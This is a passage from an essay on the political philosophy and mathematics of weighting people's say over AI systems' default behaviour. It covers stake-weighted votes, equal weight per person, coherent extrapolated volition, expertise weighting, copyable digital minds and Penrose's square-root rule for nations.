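The theorem also works if a gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Stakes are then calculated from a function of each person's welfare that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. For example, a change might raise a well-off user's welfare from 16 to 25 and lower a badly-off non-user's from 9 to 1. In plain welfare, the user has more at stake, 9 against 8, so the change passes. In square roots, the user gains 1 (from 4 to 5) and the non-user loses 2 (from 3 to 1), so the change fails.

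Angell and Huseby oppose this version because, they argue, it could give someone whom a decision barely touches more votes than someone whose life depends on it, only because the first is slightly worse off. That doesn't follow, since the formula gives almost no votes to a person with almost nothing to gain or lose, however badly off she is. Their other objection is harder to answer. People disagree about what justice requires, and whoever chooses the function settles that question before anyone votes. But any way of calculating stakes includes some such judgment. Counting every unit of welfare equally is also a view about justice, and Angell and Huseby themselves suggest that autonomy matters more for people who have little of it.

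### Who has a stake depends on the options

Suppose an AI company can afford only one repair this year. It can stop its model from giving wrong drug doses, or stop it from marking down job applicants with foreign names. If only people left better or worse off than before count as affected, then repairing the doses affects only patients and repairing the scoring affects only applicants. Nobody could tell who should take part in the decision until the company had already made it.

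Robert Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), concluded that the all-affected principle has to include everyone whom a decision could possibly affect. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, explains that this gives nearly everybody a possible interest in nearly every decision, because any dollar or hour that goes to one purpose could have gone to another. Goodin accepted that, ideally, almost every person alive would have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it was made. He granted that this was impractical and proposed looking for workable approximations. Lagerspetz objects that people turned to the principle to learn where to draw the line between those who get a say and those who don't, and this version provides no such line.

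Measuring stakes between options solves part of the problem. Once the two repairs are listed as options, patients and applicants both have a stake in the choice, whichever is chosen. But the stakes still depend on who wrote the list, since a third group might have wanted a different repair. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a limit for states, which would count everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. For an AI company whose model anyone in the world might encounter, the same test would include a very large number of people. Proportional weights make that easier to accept, because most of those people would have a weight close to zero on any one decision.

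Weighting votes by stake gives people with nothing at stake no votes, so they can't defeat those who care about the outcome. Goodin thought that including them did no harm. If a million people with nothing at stake vote at random, he argued, their votes cancel out and leave the decision to the thousand who care. But the gap between yes and no among a million random voters is typically about a thousand, enough to defeat a unanimous group of a thousand about one time in six. And as Lagerspetz points out, real people also vote from prejudice or trivial interests. If 50.1 percent of the million vote against the thousand, their margin of 2,000 votes is twice what they need to cancel out the thousand's votes.

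### Exaggerated stakes

If officials ask people to report their own stakes, people have a strong incentive to exaggerate. In the example, each of the three users could report a gain of 2 instead of 1, and the change would pass 6 to 5. The non-user could respond by reporting a loss of 50. If the largest allowed report were 10, everyone would soon report 10 and the change would pass 30 to 10, the same 3-to-1 ratio as with equal votes.

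The incentive to lie comes from how the weights are set. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, nobody gains by voting insincerely between two options. Officials could therefore base the weights on public facts. For example, a regulator might give job applicants more votes than recruiters on a hiring model, and patients more than administrators on a medical one. These categories are crude, and whoever defines them gains some of the power the votes were supposed to distribute, but a person can't increase her weight by exaggerating her stake.

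Another remedy, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971, is to charge a person only if her report changes the result, and to charge her whatever the others lose by it. Suppose a user who stands to gain 1 reports a gain of 4, so that the change passes 6 to 5. The other two users gain 2 between them and the non-user loses 5, so she has to pay their net loss of 3 for a benefit of 1. If she had reported honestly, the change would have failed and she would have paid nothing.

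But the honest non-user also has to pay the charge. Her report of 5 blocks a change worth 3 to the users, so she pays 3 to avoid an injury. Because the payments are in money, the scheme also measures what people are able and willing to pay, which brings back the influence of wealth that stake weights were meant to remove. If the three users would each pay $100 for the change and the non-user could raise only $200 to stop it, the change would pass even though she has more to lose.

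Goodin and Ana Tanasoca proposed in 2014 that everyone should get the same total number of votes to divide among the decisions that affect them. Someone who exaggerates one stake then has fewer votes for everything else. In Angell and Huseby's example, each person would spend nearly all her votes on her own proposal, and all three would pass without any official measuring people's stakes. But somebody with a great deal at stake across many decisions would get no more votes than somebody with little at stake in any. Angell and Huseby object that this equalizes votes for its own sake, when the purpose of a vote is to give people some control over their lives. They grant that it might be a reasonable compromise in practice, since measuring everyone's stakes would be difficult and could invade people's privacy.

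Wealth can give people more influence even when votes are free, because people who own more have more that a decision can affect. Angell and Huseby reply that having a large sum of money at stake need not mean having a strong interest. A small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with one investment among many. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence in total than some poor people.

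### Preferences that shouldn't count

Weighting votes by how strongly people feel would give extra weight to a man who badly wants a model to write threatening messages to his former wife, and to someone who is deeply distressed that the model helps gay couples plan their weddings.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey exclude this kind of claim by measuring interests instead of feelings, so a strong opinion alone doesn't give anyone more power. Angell and Huseby assume that any reasonable version of the principle includes a moral filter that excludes interests in harming others. Such a filter easily excludes the man's threats, but less obvious cases are harder because, as Lagerspetz explains, a definition of harm has to leave out other people's disapproval without letting officials tell everyone what is good for them. For example, a parent who objects to a chatbot's conversations with her teenage son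 may be interfering or may be protecting him, and whoever applies the filter must decide which to determine whether she has a stake.

### Protection instead of power

Someone could accept that non-users often have the most at stake and still deny them votes. The non-user who would lose 5 needs above all to avoid the loss, and votes don't guarantee that. If six users rather than three each gained 1 unit, the change would pass 6 to 5 and she would lose just as much. Stake weights therefore need to be combined with rights. A right against serious injury, like OpenAI's limits on harm to others, would protect her however many users there were. Angell and Huseby themselves hold that people's equal moral worth forbids sacrificing the vital interests of some for the benefit of others, except in extreme cases.

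Rights also protect people who can't vote or don't know that they should. For example, an applicant may never learn which model rejected her. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give trustees some or all of the share of power belonging to people who can't represent themselves, such as young children, but trustees also have to notice a problem before they can act on it.

Being affected by a decision isn't always a reason for having power over it, either. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* criticizes arguments for global democracy for not specifying what is wrong with affecting people. An AI company loses customers when a rival releases a better model, but few people would give it a vote on the release. People may still be owed something without a vote. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the philosopher Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind argues that where egalitarian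 norms of justice apply to an AI system, it must be publicly justifiable, support citizens' rights, and produce fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off.

When people have protection but no power, somebody else decides what the protection covers, as OpenAI did when it loosened its rule on side effects. Their protectors can also misjudge what they need. *Which Humans?* warns that designing child-welfare systems without caseworkers, foster youth and foster families can lead to decisions that harm those young people. Hearing from these groups might be enough to supply the missing knowledge, but an agency can ignore what they say.

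Some proposals give non-users a limited say. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, look for ways to let the public contest AI systems. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes collecting individuals' reports of problems after a system's release. Many reports together may reveal a pattern of unfair treatment that one rejected applicant couldn't detect from her own case. Such reports could force a company to reconsider a default without giving outsiders control over it, although somebody still has to decide how many reports are enough.

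Where people risk serious injury, then, the better case is for protecting them and giving them enough power to stop the company from weakening that protection. Stake-weighted votes suit decisions about smaller gains and losses, where nobody has a right to a particular outcome.

### Fair treatment of claims

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) argue that an assistant that plans and carries out actions for a user must respond to the competing claims of the user, the company that develops it, and society. For example, a user might tell an assistant to book tables at ten restaurants so that he can choose one on the night. This gives him a little convenience but leaves the restaurants and other diners worse off. Gabriel and colleagues argue that principles suited to the assistant's field should govern the case, and that society should choose those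 principles through fair deliberation.

Society has a claim here alongside the user and the company, so the interests of non-users get serious consideration. But the diners have no power over the assistant that evening. It owes them consideration, and they have a say only as members of the society that deliberates. The three claims have no numerical weights, and an assistant that works across borders has to answer to more than one society.

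Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, not to identify the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They reject the view that a model should simply follow human intentions, or be helpful, honest and harmless, partly because such goals give too little guidance. For example, an instruction to be helpful doesn't settle whom a model should help when a recruiter and an applicant want different things.

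A claim, unlike a preference, is something a person is owed. The man with the threatening messages has a strong preference but no claim, so he gets no weight. Focusing on claims therefore helps with objectionable preferences. It also helps with exaggeration, since a person can't create a claim by insisting on it, but it doesn't determine how strong each valid claim is.

One answer is to treat claims in proportion to their strength. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that this requires some randomness in AI systems. Suppose two applicants for the same kind of job have claims of 51 and 49, and every employer uses the same model. If the model always picks the stronger claim, the second applicant never gets a job. If it picks at random with those odds, she gets almost half the offers. A lottery makes sense when the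 claims are close and the same system decides repeatedly. It is harder to defend when a change would give three users a gain of 1 each and a non-user a loss of 5. A lottery in proportion to those stakes would adopt the change three times in eight, even though the change lowers total welfare.

### Norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to adding up preferences at all. They would align each system with norms suited to its social role, such as tutor or general-purpose assistant, and have all relevant stakeholders negotiate those norms. No single list of weights could then apply to every system, because job applicants would be central to negotiating the norms for a hiring model but have almost no part in negotiating those for a math tutor.

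They favor contractualism, which means looking for terms that everyone could accept. The best-known version, by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, compares individual people's complaints one at a time and never adds them up. The non-user's complaint against the change is 5, and the strongest complaint against keeping the current default is 1, so the default stays whether there are six users or a million. This protects the non-user better than stake-weighted votes do, but it also means that a million people who would each lose 4 can't outweigh one who would lose 5, which is hard to accept.

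Actual negotiations would bring back the problem of the disagreement point, because an applicant needs a deal more than a company that can release its model without one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal also depends on who counts as a "relevant" stakeholder. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models collective control of AI from start to finish, with formal tests of how well a system respects its stakeholders' preferences, but it leaves open how to identify those stakeholders and assess their relative importance.

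## The case for equal weight per person, and the challenge from expertise

If every person counts equally, nobody has to rank stakeholders by importance. On a question that concerns everyone, such as how a widely used model should handle political topics, each of the world's roughly eight billion people would have the same weight. An AI company with 5,000 employees would count only as 5,000 people, less than a millionth of the total.

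The moral argument for equal weight starts from equal moral status, the idea that one person's life matters as much as another's, whatever she earns or knows. Equal status supports equal consideration more directly than an equal say. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that two beings with the same status can deserve different treatment. For example, doctors might give a life-saving treatment to the younger of two patients because she would benefit more. But when a decision binds everyone, whoever gives some people fewer votes is publicly telling them that their interests or judgment count for less, and owes them a reason.

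It is hard to find a reason for unequal weights that everyone could accept. An engineer may think that technical knowledge should earn extra votes, a priest may favor moral wisdom, and an investor may favor money at risk. Each can reject a ranking that puts her below the others, and equal weights avoid such a ranking. This argument is weaker where people have already agreed to unequal weights, as business partners do, but no such agreement covers AI.

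Equality also makes it harder for people to favor themselves. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines a man named Dennis who thinks he should own the world. Yudkowsky would let anyone advise him on whom a powerful AI should serve, but he would delete the adviser's own name before reading the advice, so Dennis couldn't recommend himself. Yudkowsky also imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building such an AI and fear making a terrible mistake. They consider what advice they would give an atheist American Jew building one. He would ignore an instruction to serve Islam, so they look for advice that each side would want the other to follow. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him to include the whole world.

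Even without naming anyone, people can propose general rules that happen to favor them. For example, an AI company could sincerely recommend weighting people by what they contributed. A better test than removing names is to ask what the company would advise a rival it distrusts to do, because it might not want that rival to run the world on the same principle. However, someone who is certain of being right has little reason to take this test.

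### Equality as a premise of majority rule

The American mathematician Kenneth May gave the best-known formal argument for equal votes in 1952. He considered a choice between two options in which each voter supports one or abstains, and proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule gives a result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible set of votes.
- **Anonymity:** if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
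- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if an option is tied or winning and one voter moves toward it, that option wins.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option can matter. If the options have equal votes and everyone switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must too. But neutrality requires the result to switch with the votes, so it must be a tie. If one abstainer then votes for option A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and further votes for A keep it winning. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

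May assumed anonymity rather than deriving it. Without it, many other rules qualify. For example, a rule that gives the AI company 40 votes, paying users 30, governments 20 and non-users 10, and picks the option with the larger total, meets all the other conditions. Someone who thinks owners or experts should count for more can accept May's proof and reject this one premise. Yudkowsky concedes something similar about his own proposal: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision."

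Anonymity doesn't specify who the voters are. Giving each of the four blocs one vote would satisfy it, but an employee of the company would then have far more influence than one of the billions of non-users. Equal votes also ignore how much each voter has at stake. Defenders can reply that nobody then has to measure stakes, which removes one opportunity for abuse.

### Counting everyone alive

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is a goal for a future superintelligent AI. The AI would model each living person and estimate what she would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. It would also estimate how people's views would develop if they kept growing and arguing together. It would then act where these idealized wishes agree and leave other matters alone. The programmers' wishes would count no more than anyone else's.

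Everyone enters this calculation on the same terms, but people's influence can differ. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI would also need more agreement to bring about a specific future than to prevent one. These rules, which he treats as provisional, combine equal standing with something like weighting by stake.

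Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account on an explanatory website, gives every living person equal weight but adds a check. The AI would also work out the idealized wishes of the people who had contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions. It would use those combined wishes to approve or reject the result for all humanity, but not to edit it. After a rejection, the AI would recalculate, leaving out the parts of people's wishes that would lead them to ignore everyone else if they had the power, and the new result could be rejected in the same way. The check is meant for cases where most of humanity turns out to want something monstrous, such as the right to enslave artificial beings. It may be a sensible precaution, but it gives a small group a veto that equal weighting was meant to prevent.

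Equal weights can also give a small minority enormous bargaining power. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing this in negotiations where, if talks fail, a randomly chosen person gets total power. Suppose 99 percent of people would use that power to create a future worth 1 to everyone, while 1 percent would create one worth −100 to everyone else. If talks fail, the expected value for someone in the majority is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. She would do better to accept a future worth 0 to her, so the 1 percent could demand nearly everything in exchange for doing no harm. A different fallback would avoid this without changing anyone's weight.

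Arbital presents "everyone alive" as a natural place for people with different values to agree. A commenter on the page disputes this by listing rival rules: equal weight for all creatures whose wishes an AI could work out, weight by current influence, equal weight for everyone who has ever lived, or weight for future generations. The commenter also argues that equality is a poor way to avoid conflict, because it takes influence from the researchers, investors and regulators who could obstruct the project. That is a good objection if the aim is to get powerful people to cooperate, but in fairness, their ability to obstruct a project doesn't entitle them to more weight.

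### Finding the people who should count

Most AI systems don't affect everyone alive. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, start from a system's stakeholders, meaning the people it will affect. Ideally, developers would consider all of their preferences. When developers can't ask everyone, Conitzer and colleagues suggest questioning a representative sample, drawing on methods for choosing citizens' assemblies. Alternatively, stakeholders could elect representatives or delegate their right to give feedback to someone they trust.

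Giving each stakeholder equal weight may require weighting survey answers differently when some groups are underrepresented among respondents. Suppose 60 percent of a hiring model's stakeholders are job applicants, but only 10 of the 100 people who answer a survey are applicants. To represent the stakeholder population, each applicant's answer must have a weight of 6 and each other answer a weight of 40/90, or about 0.44. If all 100 answers have the same weight, applicants get a tenth of the total weight instead of three-fifths.

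Some stakeholders can't answer surveys. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15, so under equal weights somebody would have to cast about a quarter of the votes on children's behalf. If two parents split the votes of their four children, each parent would cast three votes, while a childless adult would cast one. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives might speak for small children and animals. This would avoid giving parents of large families extra votes, but someone would have to choose the representatives, as with any proxy.

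Extrapolation doesn't remove the problem. Yudkowsky worries that an infant's mind, extrapolated on its own, might not include a wish to become an ordinary human adult. So he would count infants but let humanity's combined wishes influence how they grow up.

Future people are an even harder case. If 100 billion people will live after the present generation, equal weight would give them about 93 percent of the total, and their representatives could outvote everyone alive today. Excluding future people leaves their interests to people who, Baum warns, tend to value the future less than the present. Reserving a tenth of the votes for their representatives would be a compromise, but it would give up equal weight per person.

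Arbital defends counting only living humans partly because animals and the dead can't protest or withdraw support. Yet it includes young children and isolated tribes, who also have little power to protest, because ignoring them would be unfair. These reasons conflict, since animals are excluded partly for that same lack of power. Arbital's better argument is that excluding animals is easier to correct than including them. If humanity's idealized wishes favor including animals, the AI can add them later, whereas animals counted from the start might have preferences that people would deeply regret having included. Even so, animals would depend on humans to include them.

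### Voters who can be copied

*One person, one vote* assumes that people can't quickly produce more voters. That assumption could fail if some AI systems come to deserve a vote. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines Emma, a software emulation of a human brain owned by a company. Emma thinks much as an ordinary adult does, but she can't vote, own property or sign contracts, and the company doesn't let her express political views. The paper argues that this plausibly wrongs her, because anyone with her abilities has a strong interest in having a say over the rules they live under. Nobody has built such an emulation, and Bostrom and Shulman say only that it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious to any degree.

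If a person deserves a vote, an exact copy of that person seems to deserve one too. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. But software is cheap to copy. A thousand digital minds that doubled every month would outnumber humanity in 23 months. Whoever could pay for the hardware could create a majority of voters and so control taxes, welfare payments and property law.

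Online votes already have a milder version of this problem when one person votes from several accounts. Conitzer and colleagues call a voting rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by using extra accounts. An identity check can expose ten accounts that belong to one human, but it wouldn't help against ten copies of Emma, because each would be a real mind.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest several remedies, and test them by asking what people would accept if humans could copy themselves:

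| Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Copies share their creator's vote | Minds with equal status get unequal votes |
| Quotas on making new minds | Restricts freedom to reproduce |
| A bond to cover each new mind's needs | Favors creators who can afford it |
| New minds designed to support human privileges | Their consent may mean little |

Having an original and its 99 copies share one vote seems fair on the day of copying, when they all want the same things. It also removes the incentive to make copies to win elections, just as splitting a party into copies that share its weight doesn't change the weighted Nash bargain. But twenty years later, each copy might have its own friends and opinions and still have only a hundredth of a vote, while a similar mind that was never copied would have a full vote. The rule also wouldn't stop a company from gaining votes by training many slightly different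 minds from scratch.

Limits on reproduction avoid creating second-class voters. Shulman and Bostrom argue that people would accept such limits for humans if a machine could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. But the limits would be hard to enforce. In a later paper, they say that society would need to monitor any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally made copies, which would deter the practice but penalize the copies for their maker's offense.

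Designing new minds to uphold human privileges might prevent conflict, but the same technique could produce voters who support whatever their maker wants. Refusing to build minds that deserve a vote would avoid the whole problem, but Baum points out that this could mean giving up some of the most capable AI systems.

Sharing resources with digital minds is easier than sharing votes with them. Shulman and Bostrom argue that in a vastly richer future, 0.01 percent of the resources might give humans more than 90 percent of what they could want. But 0.01 percent of the votes wouldn't protect even that share, so humans would need a constitutional guarantee that the majority couldn't repeal.

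People can also manipulate an equal count by killing some of those who would be counted. In an example from Baum's 2024 paper, one country builds a powerful AI that will follow the combined values of everyone alive. A second country kills the first country's population, and the AI then follows the values of the survivors. Nothing in the counting rule excludes this result, because the dead no longer have standing. Baum adds that past genocides have the same effect, because Indigenous peoples would have more weight in any count of living people if colonizers had not killed so many of them.

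Fixing the list of voters before anyone knows what the AI will decide would reduce the incentive to kill or copy people, but it would exclude those born later and wouldn't correct for past killings. Baum concludes that designers need a separate ethical standard for judging manipulation. He also warns that designers can choose a defensible rule for a bad reason. For example, a company could count all humans equally because it expects its own position to win that vote, and choose another rule when it expects to lose.

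### Giving more weight to people who know more

Baum distinguishes two reasons for consulting everyone: people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and a crowd may reach better answers than an individual. The second reason supports equal votes only if they produce the best answers. If some people judge better than others, that reason supports giving the better judges more weight.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill argued that nearly all literate, taxpaying adults, including women, should have a vote, and that better-educated people should have more than one. If two people share a concern and one is wiser, he argued, justice doesn't require treating their opinions as equal. He rejected extra votes for wealth. Instead, he proposed using occupation and education as rough evidence of judgment, with examinations so that poor people could also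 qualify. He also insisted that the educated must never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else.

Mill had no formula for the number of extra votes. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might depart from anonymity when some evaluators are more experienced, and cite work from 1982 by the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush. In that work, each voter judges which of two options is correct and is right with probability p. The group is most likely to be right if each vote has a weight of

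log(p / (1 − p))

and the larger total wins. A voter who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because her vote is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose a panel has to judge whether a new default will cause more medical errors than the old one. One member, the expert, is right 90 percent of the time, and the other four are each right 60 percent of the time. If each vote is weighted by the natural log of the member's odds of being right, the expert's weight is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and the other four have a combined weight of 4 × log(0.6/0.4) = 1.62. The expert therefore decides the outcome even if all four disagree with her. The panel is then right 90 percent of the time, compared with about 79 percent under equal votes.

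The formula comes from comparing how likely the votes would be if each answer were correct. If the expert says yes and the others say no, the chance of that pattern is 0.9 × 0.4⁴ = 0.0230 if yes is correct and 0.1 × 0.6⁴ = 0.0130 if no is correct. Yes therefore has a 64 percent chance of being right. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, so the panel can add up weights.

The expert's advantage shrinks as the group grows:

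| Expert's accuracy | Weight | Voters at 0.6 needed to outvote her |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 12 |

If voters' errors are independent, a simple majority of 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time is right about 98 percent of the time. A large electorate then has little to gain from giving experts' votes more weight.

Errors often aren't independent. Suppose two experts, each right 90 percent of the time, rely on the same company test and always agree. The rule would give them a combined weight of 4.39, so it would take eleven ordinary voters to outvote them. But the two opinions contain no more evidence than one, which six ordinary voters should be able to outweigh. Likewise, a large majority of ordinary voters who all read the same news story may be repeating a single mistake.

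The rule also assumes that both answers are equally likely before anyone votes and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. When the expert says a default is safe and the other four disagree, there is a 36 percent chance that it is unsafe. If wrongly approving it would be much worse than wrongly rejecting it, the panel should reject it, despite the expert's larger weight. How much worse one mistake is than the other depends on whose injuries and whose convenience count, which can't be determined from the voters' accuracy.

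The log-odds rule does not help when interests conflict. Suppose everyone agrees that a faster default would save each user a minute a day and cause one serious injury a year among non-users. The panel members can still disagree about whether to adopt it, but they are not disagreeing about a fact, so p, the probability that a member is right, has no meaning. Mill might reply that some people are also better judges of what is fair. That may be true, but we cannot calculate their accuracy without an agreed list of correct answers, and none exists.

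### Who decides who is competent

Factual accuracy is also hard to measure. In the five-member panel, the expert should decide alone only if she is right more than about 83.5 percent of the time. But an expert who is right 80 percent of the time has about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least 90 percent on a test of 20 past questions. Whoever chooses the questions can also make some candidates look better than others.

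Yudkowsky rejects weighting people by wisdom for a related reason. If the AI listened to people who considered themselves wise, it would reward them for thinking highly of themselves. If the programmers defined wisdom, they would be taking over the world "by proxy". He would have the AI extrapolate what everyone would want if they were wiser, instead of selecting the wise. No one would get a larger vote, but the programmers would still have to define what it means to know more or think better.

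Officials can abuse tests of competence, as they did in the American South, where they used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting well into the 1960s. Even a fairly run test can select a group with a shared bias. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues against Mill's scheme that educated people may share other traits that worsen their political judgment, and that these could cancel out the benefits of education. An AI company's engineers may know more than anyone else about how often a model fails, but they share an employer that profits from releasing it.

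These objections are weakest when a panel can check predictions against events. It could weight forecasters by their record on questions such as how many medical errors a default will cause, and then give everyone an equal vote on whether the benefit justifies that number. The experts' forecast could still decide the vote, but people could later check it against a count of the errors, provided that someone other than the company collected the data.

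## The case for weighting nations, and how large each weight should be

If every person had equal weight, people in India and China would cast more than a third of the votes on how a widely used model discusses religion or politics, and Estonians would cast about one vote in 6,000. Many Estonians would object that they should decide how a model talks to Estonian schoolchildren, just as they decide what their schools teach. Giving nations their own weights would protect this kind of self-government.

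Nations also differ in their laws and customs. A remark about a politician may be fair comment in one country and defamation in another. People who live under those laws are better placed than an AI company's staff abroad to judge how an AI's default behavior will affect people there. States can also enforce their decisions by fining a company, blocking its product or closing its data centers, so a worldwide rule they reject may have little effect.

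A state's interests matter because its people's interests do, and the state may represent them badly. A minority that loses every national vote has no say in an assembly where its government speaks for the whole country. Weighting a dictatorship by population gives a few officials the influence of millions of people who can't remove them.

The reasons for weighting nations conflict when a government doesn't answer to its citizens. The argument from self-government doesn't support giving such a government any weight, but the need for enforcement is a reason to include it if it is powerful. An assembly could admit only elected governments, but someone would have to judge the elections, and the excluded governments could ignore the assembly's rules.

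### A million people and a billion

Suppose a world assembly has many members, including one country of a million people and another of a billion. One vote per state gives the two countries equal weight. Votes in proportion to population give the larger country 1,000 times the weight of the smaller. Lionel Penrose's square-root rule gives it about 32 times the weight, because the square root of 1,000 is 31.6. Penrose proposed the rule in 1946 for the United Nations General Assembly, which he hoped would grow into a kind of world government, according to *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (Machover, 2007).

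Penrose wanted every citizen to have the same influence, wherever she lived. A citizen changes the assembly's decision only if her vote decides her nation's vote and her nation's vote then decides the assembly's:

citizen's influence = P(she decides the national vote) × P(her nation decides the assembly's vote)

To find the first probability, suppose that each of n citizens votes yes or no by tossing a fair coin, and that n is odd. One citizen's vote matters only if the other n − 1 split evenly. The chance of that is the number of ways to pick half of them, divided by the number of ways they could all vote:

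(n − 1)! / [((n − 1)/2)! × ((n − 1)/2)! × 2<sup>n−1</sup>] ≈ √(2/(πn))

If the other voters decide by coin toss, the chance that they tie is 1/2 with two of them and 3/8 with four. When their number n is large, the chance falls in proportion to 1/√n, because the gap between yes and no votes is typically about √n, so an exact tie is one of roughly √n likely results.

A citizen has about one chance in 1,250 of deciding the national vote in a country of a million people, and about one in 39,600 in a country of a billion. Her chance is only 32 times smaller in the larger country, although its population is a thousand times larger. To give citizens of both countries equal influence, the larger country needs 32 times the smaller one's voting power in the assembly.

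In a large assembly with no dominant member, a nation's voting power is roughly proportional to its share of the votes. Machover reports that for the 27 members of the European Union, square-root weights match voting power best when a decision needs about 61.6 percent of the total weight, and that any threshold between 55 and 69 percent works almost as well.

### Real elections are less close

National votes are almost never as close as they would be if everyone voted by tossing a coin. If a billion people did that, the typical gap between yes and no would be about 32,000 votes, or 0.003 percent of the total.

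In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, Gelman, Katz and Bafumi tested the assumption that votes behave like coin tosses. If they did, percentage margins would shrink as n<sup>−0.5</sup>, where n is the number of voters. In state results for US presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, margins shrank only as n<sup>−0.16</sup>. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its typical margin would be about a sixth of Vermont's under the coin-toss assumption, but more than half of Vermont's according to the fitted curve. Elections to Congress and state legislatures, and national elections in Europe, showed a similarly weak relationship between margins and the number of voters.

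A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and adding more voters doesn't average that out. Gelman and his colleagues tested this by removing the national swing from each presidential election and shuffling the 435 congressional districts at random into artificial states. Margins then shrank with the number of voters, n, as n<sup>−0.494</sup>, very close to the n<sup>−0.5</sup> that the square-root rule requires. The rule's mathematics is therefore correct, but it assumes that voters don't influence one another or react to the same events.

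If percentage margins are equally spread out in large and small countries, a citizen's chance of deciding a national vote falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n. Equal influence then requires weights in proportion to population:

| Rule | Weights, large to small | Influence per citizen if votes are coin tosses | Influence per citizen if margins don't shrink with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 1 to 1 | 32 times greater in the small country | 1,000 times greater in the small country |
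| Square root | 32 to 1 | Equal | 32 times greater in the small country |
| Population | 1,000 to 1 | 32 times greater in the large country | Equal |

Gelman and his colleagues suggest that margins may shrink slightly as the number of voters, n, grows, roughly in proportion to n<sup>−0.1</sup>. That would make the fair ratio about 500 to 1, much closer to the population ratio than to its square root. *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay* (2022) addresses this criticism using models in which voters' opinions are correlated.

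Defenders of the square-root rule can reply that a constitution should last for generations and shouldn't depend on past votes. They can defend coin tossing as a neutral assumption for people who know nothing about future votes. But such people could just as well assume that each country will lean one way by an unknown amount, which leads to weights proportional to population rather than to its square root.

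### Strength and uniformity of opinion

Equal influence isn't the only possible aim. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, look for the weights that produce the most total welfare when each country sends one representative to vote yes or no. They prove that a country's weight should equal the net benefit its people can expect from a yes when their representative votes yes:

w<sub>i</sub> = E[sum of the gains and losses of country i's citizens, given that its representative votes yes]

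Suppose 62 percent of a country favors a proposal and 38 percent opposes it, everyone cares equally, and the country's representative votes with the majority. Passing the proposal would benefit 62 percent of the population and harm 38 percent, a surplus of 24 percent of the population. The country's weight is the average surplus over all the votes it might face. Adding up these weights gives the best available estimate of total welfare, because the assembly sees only how the representatives voted.

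Barberà and Jackson's simplest example has two countries with one citizen each and a third with three. If all five people vote independently, the third country's citizens all agree a quarter of the time, giving the majority a surplus of 3, and split 2 to 1 the rest of the time, giving it a surplus of 1. The average surplus is 1.5, so the efficient weights are 1, 1 and 1.5, and any two countries can outvote the third. Total expected welfare is 1.75, compared with 1.5 under population weights, which would let the third country decide every vote.

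If the three citizens always agree, their surplus is always 3. The efficient weights are then 1, 1 and 3, so the third country wins every vote and the other two have no power. Efficiency can therefore require very unequal treatment.

Barberà and Jackson imagine that larger countries contain blocs, such as farmers or union members, whose members always agree but vote independently of other blocs. If every bloc in the world has a million members, the small country has one bloc and the large country has a thousand. The efficient weights for the large and small countries are then about 25 to 1, close to the square-root ratio. If both countries have the same number of blocs, the ratio is 1,000 to 1. Either ratio would halve if people in the large country cared half as much about the decision.

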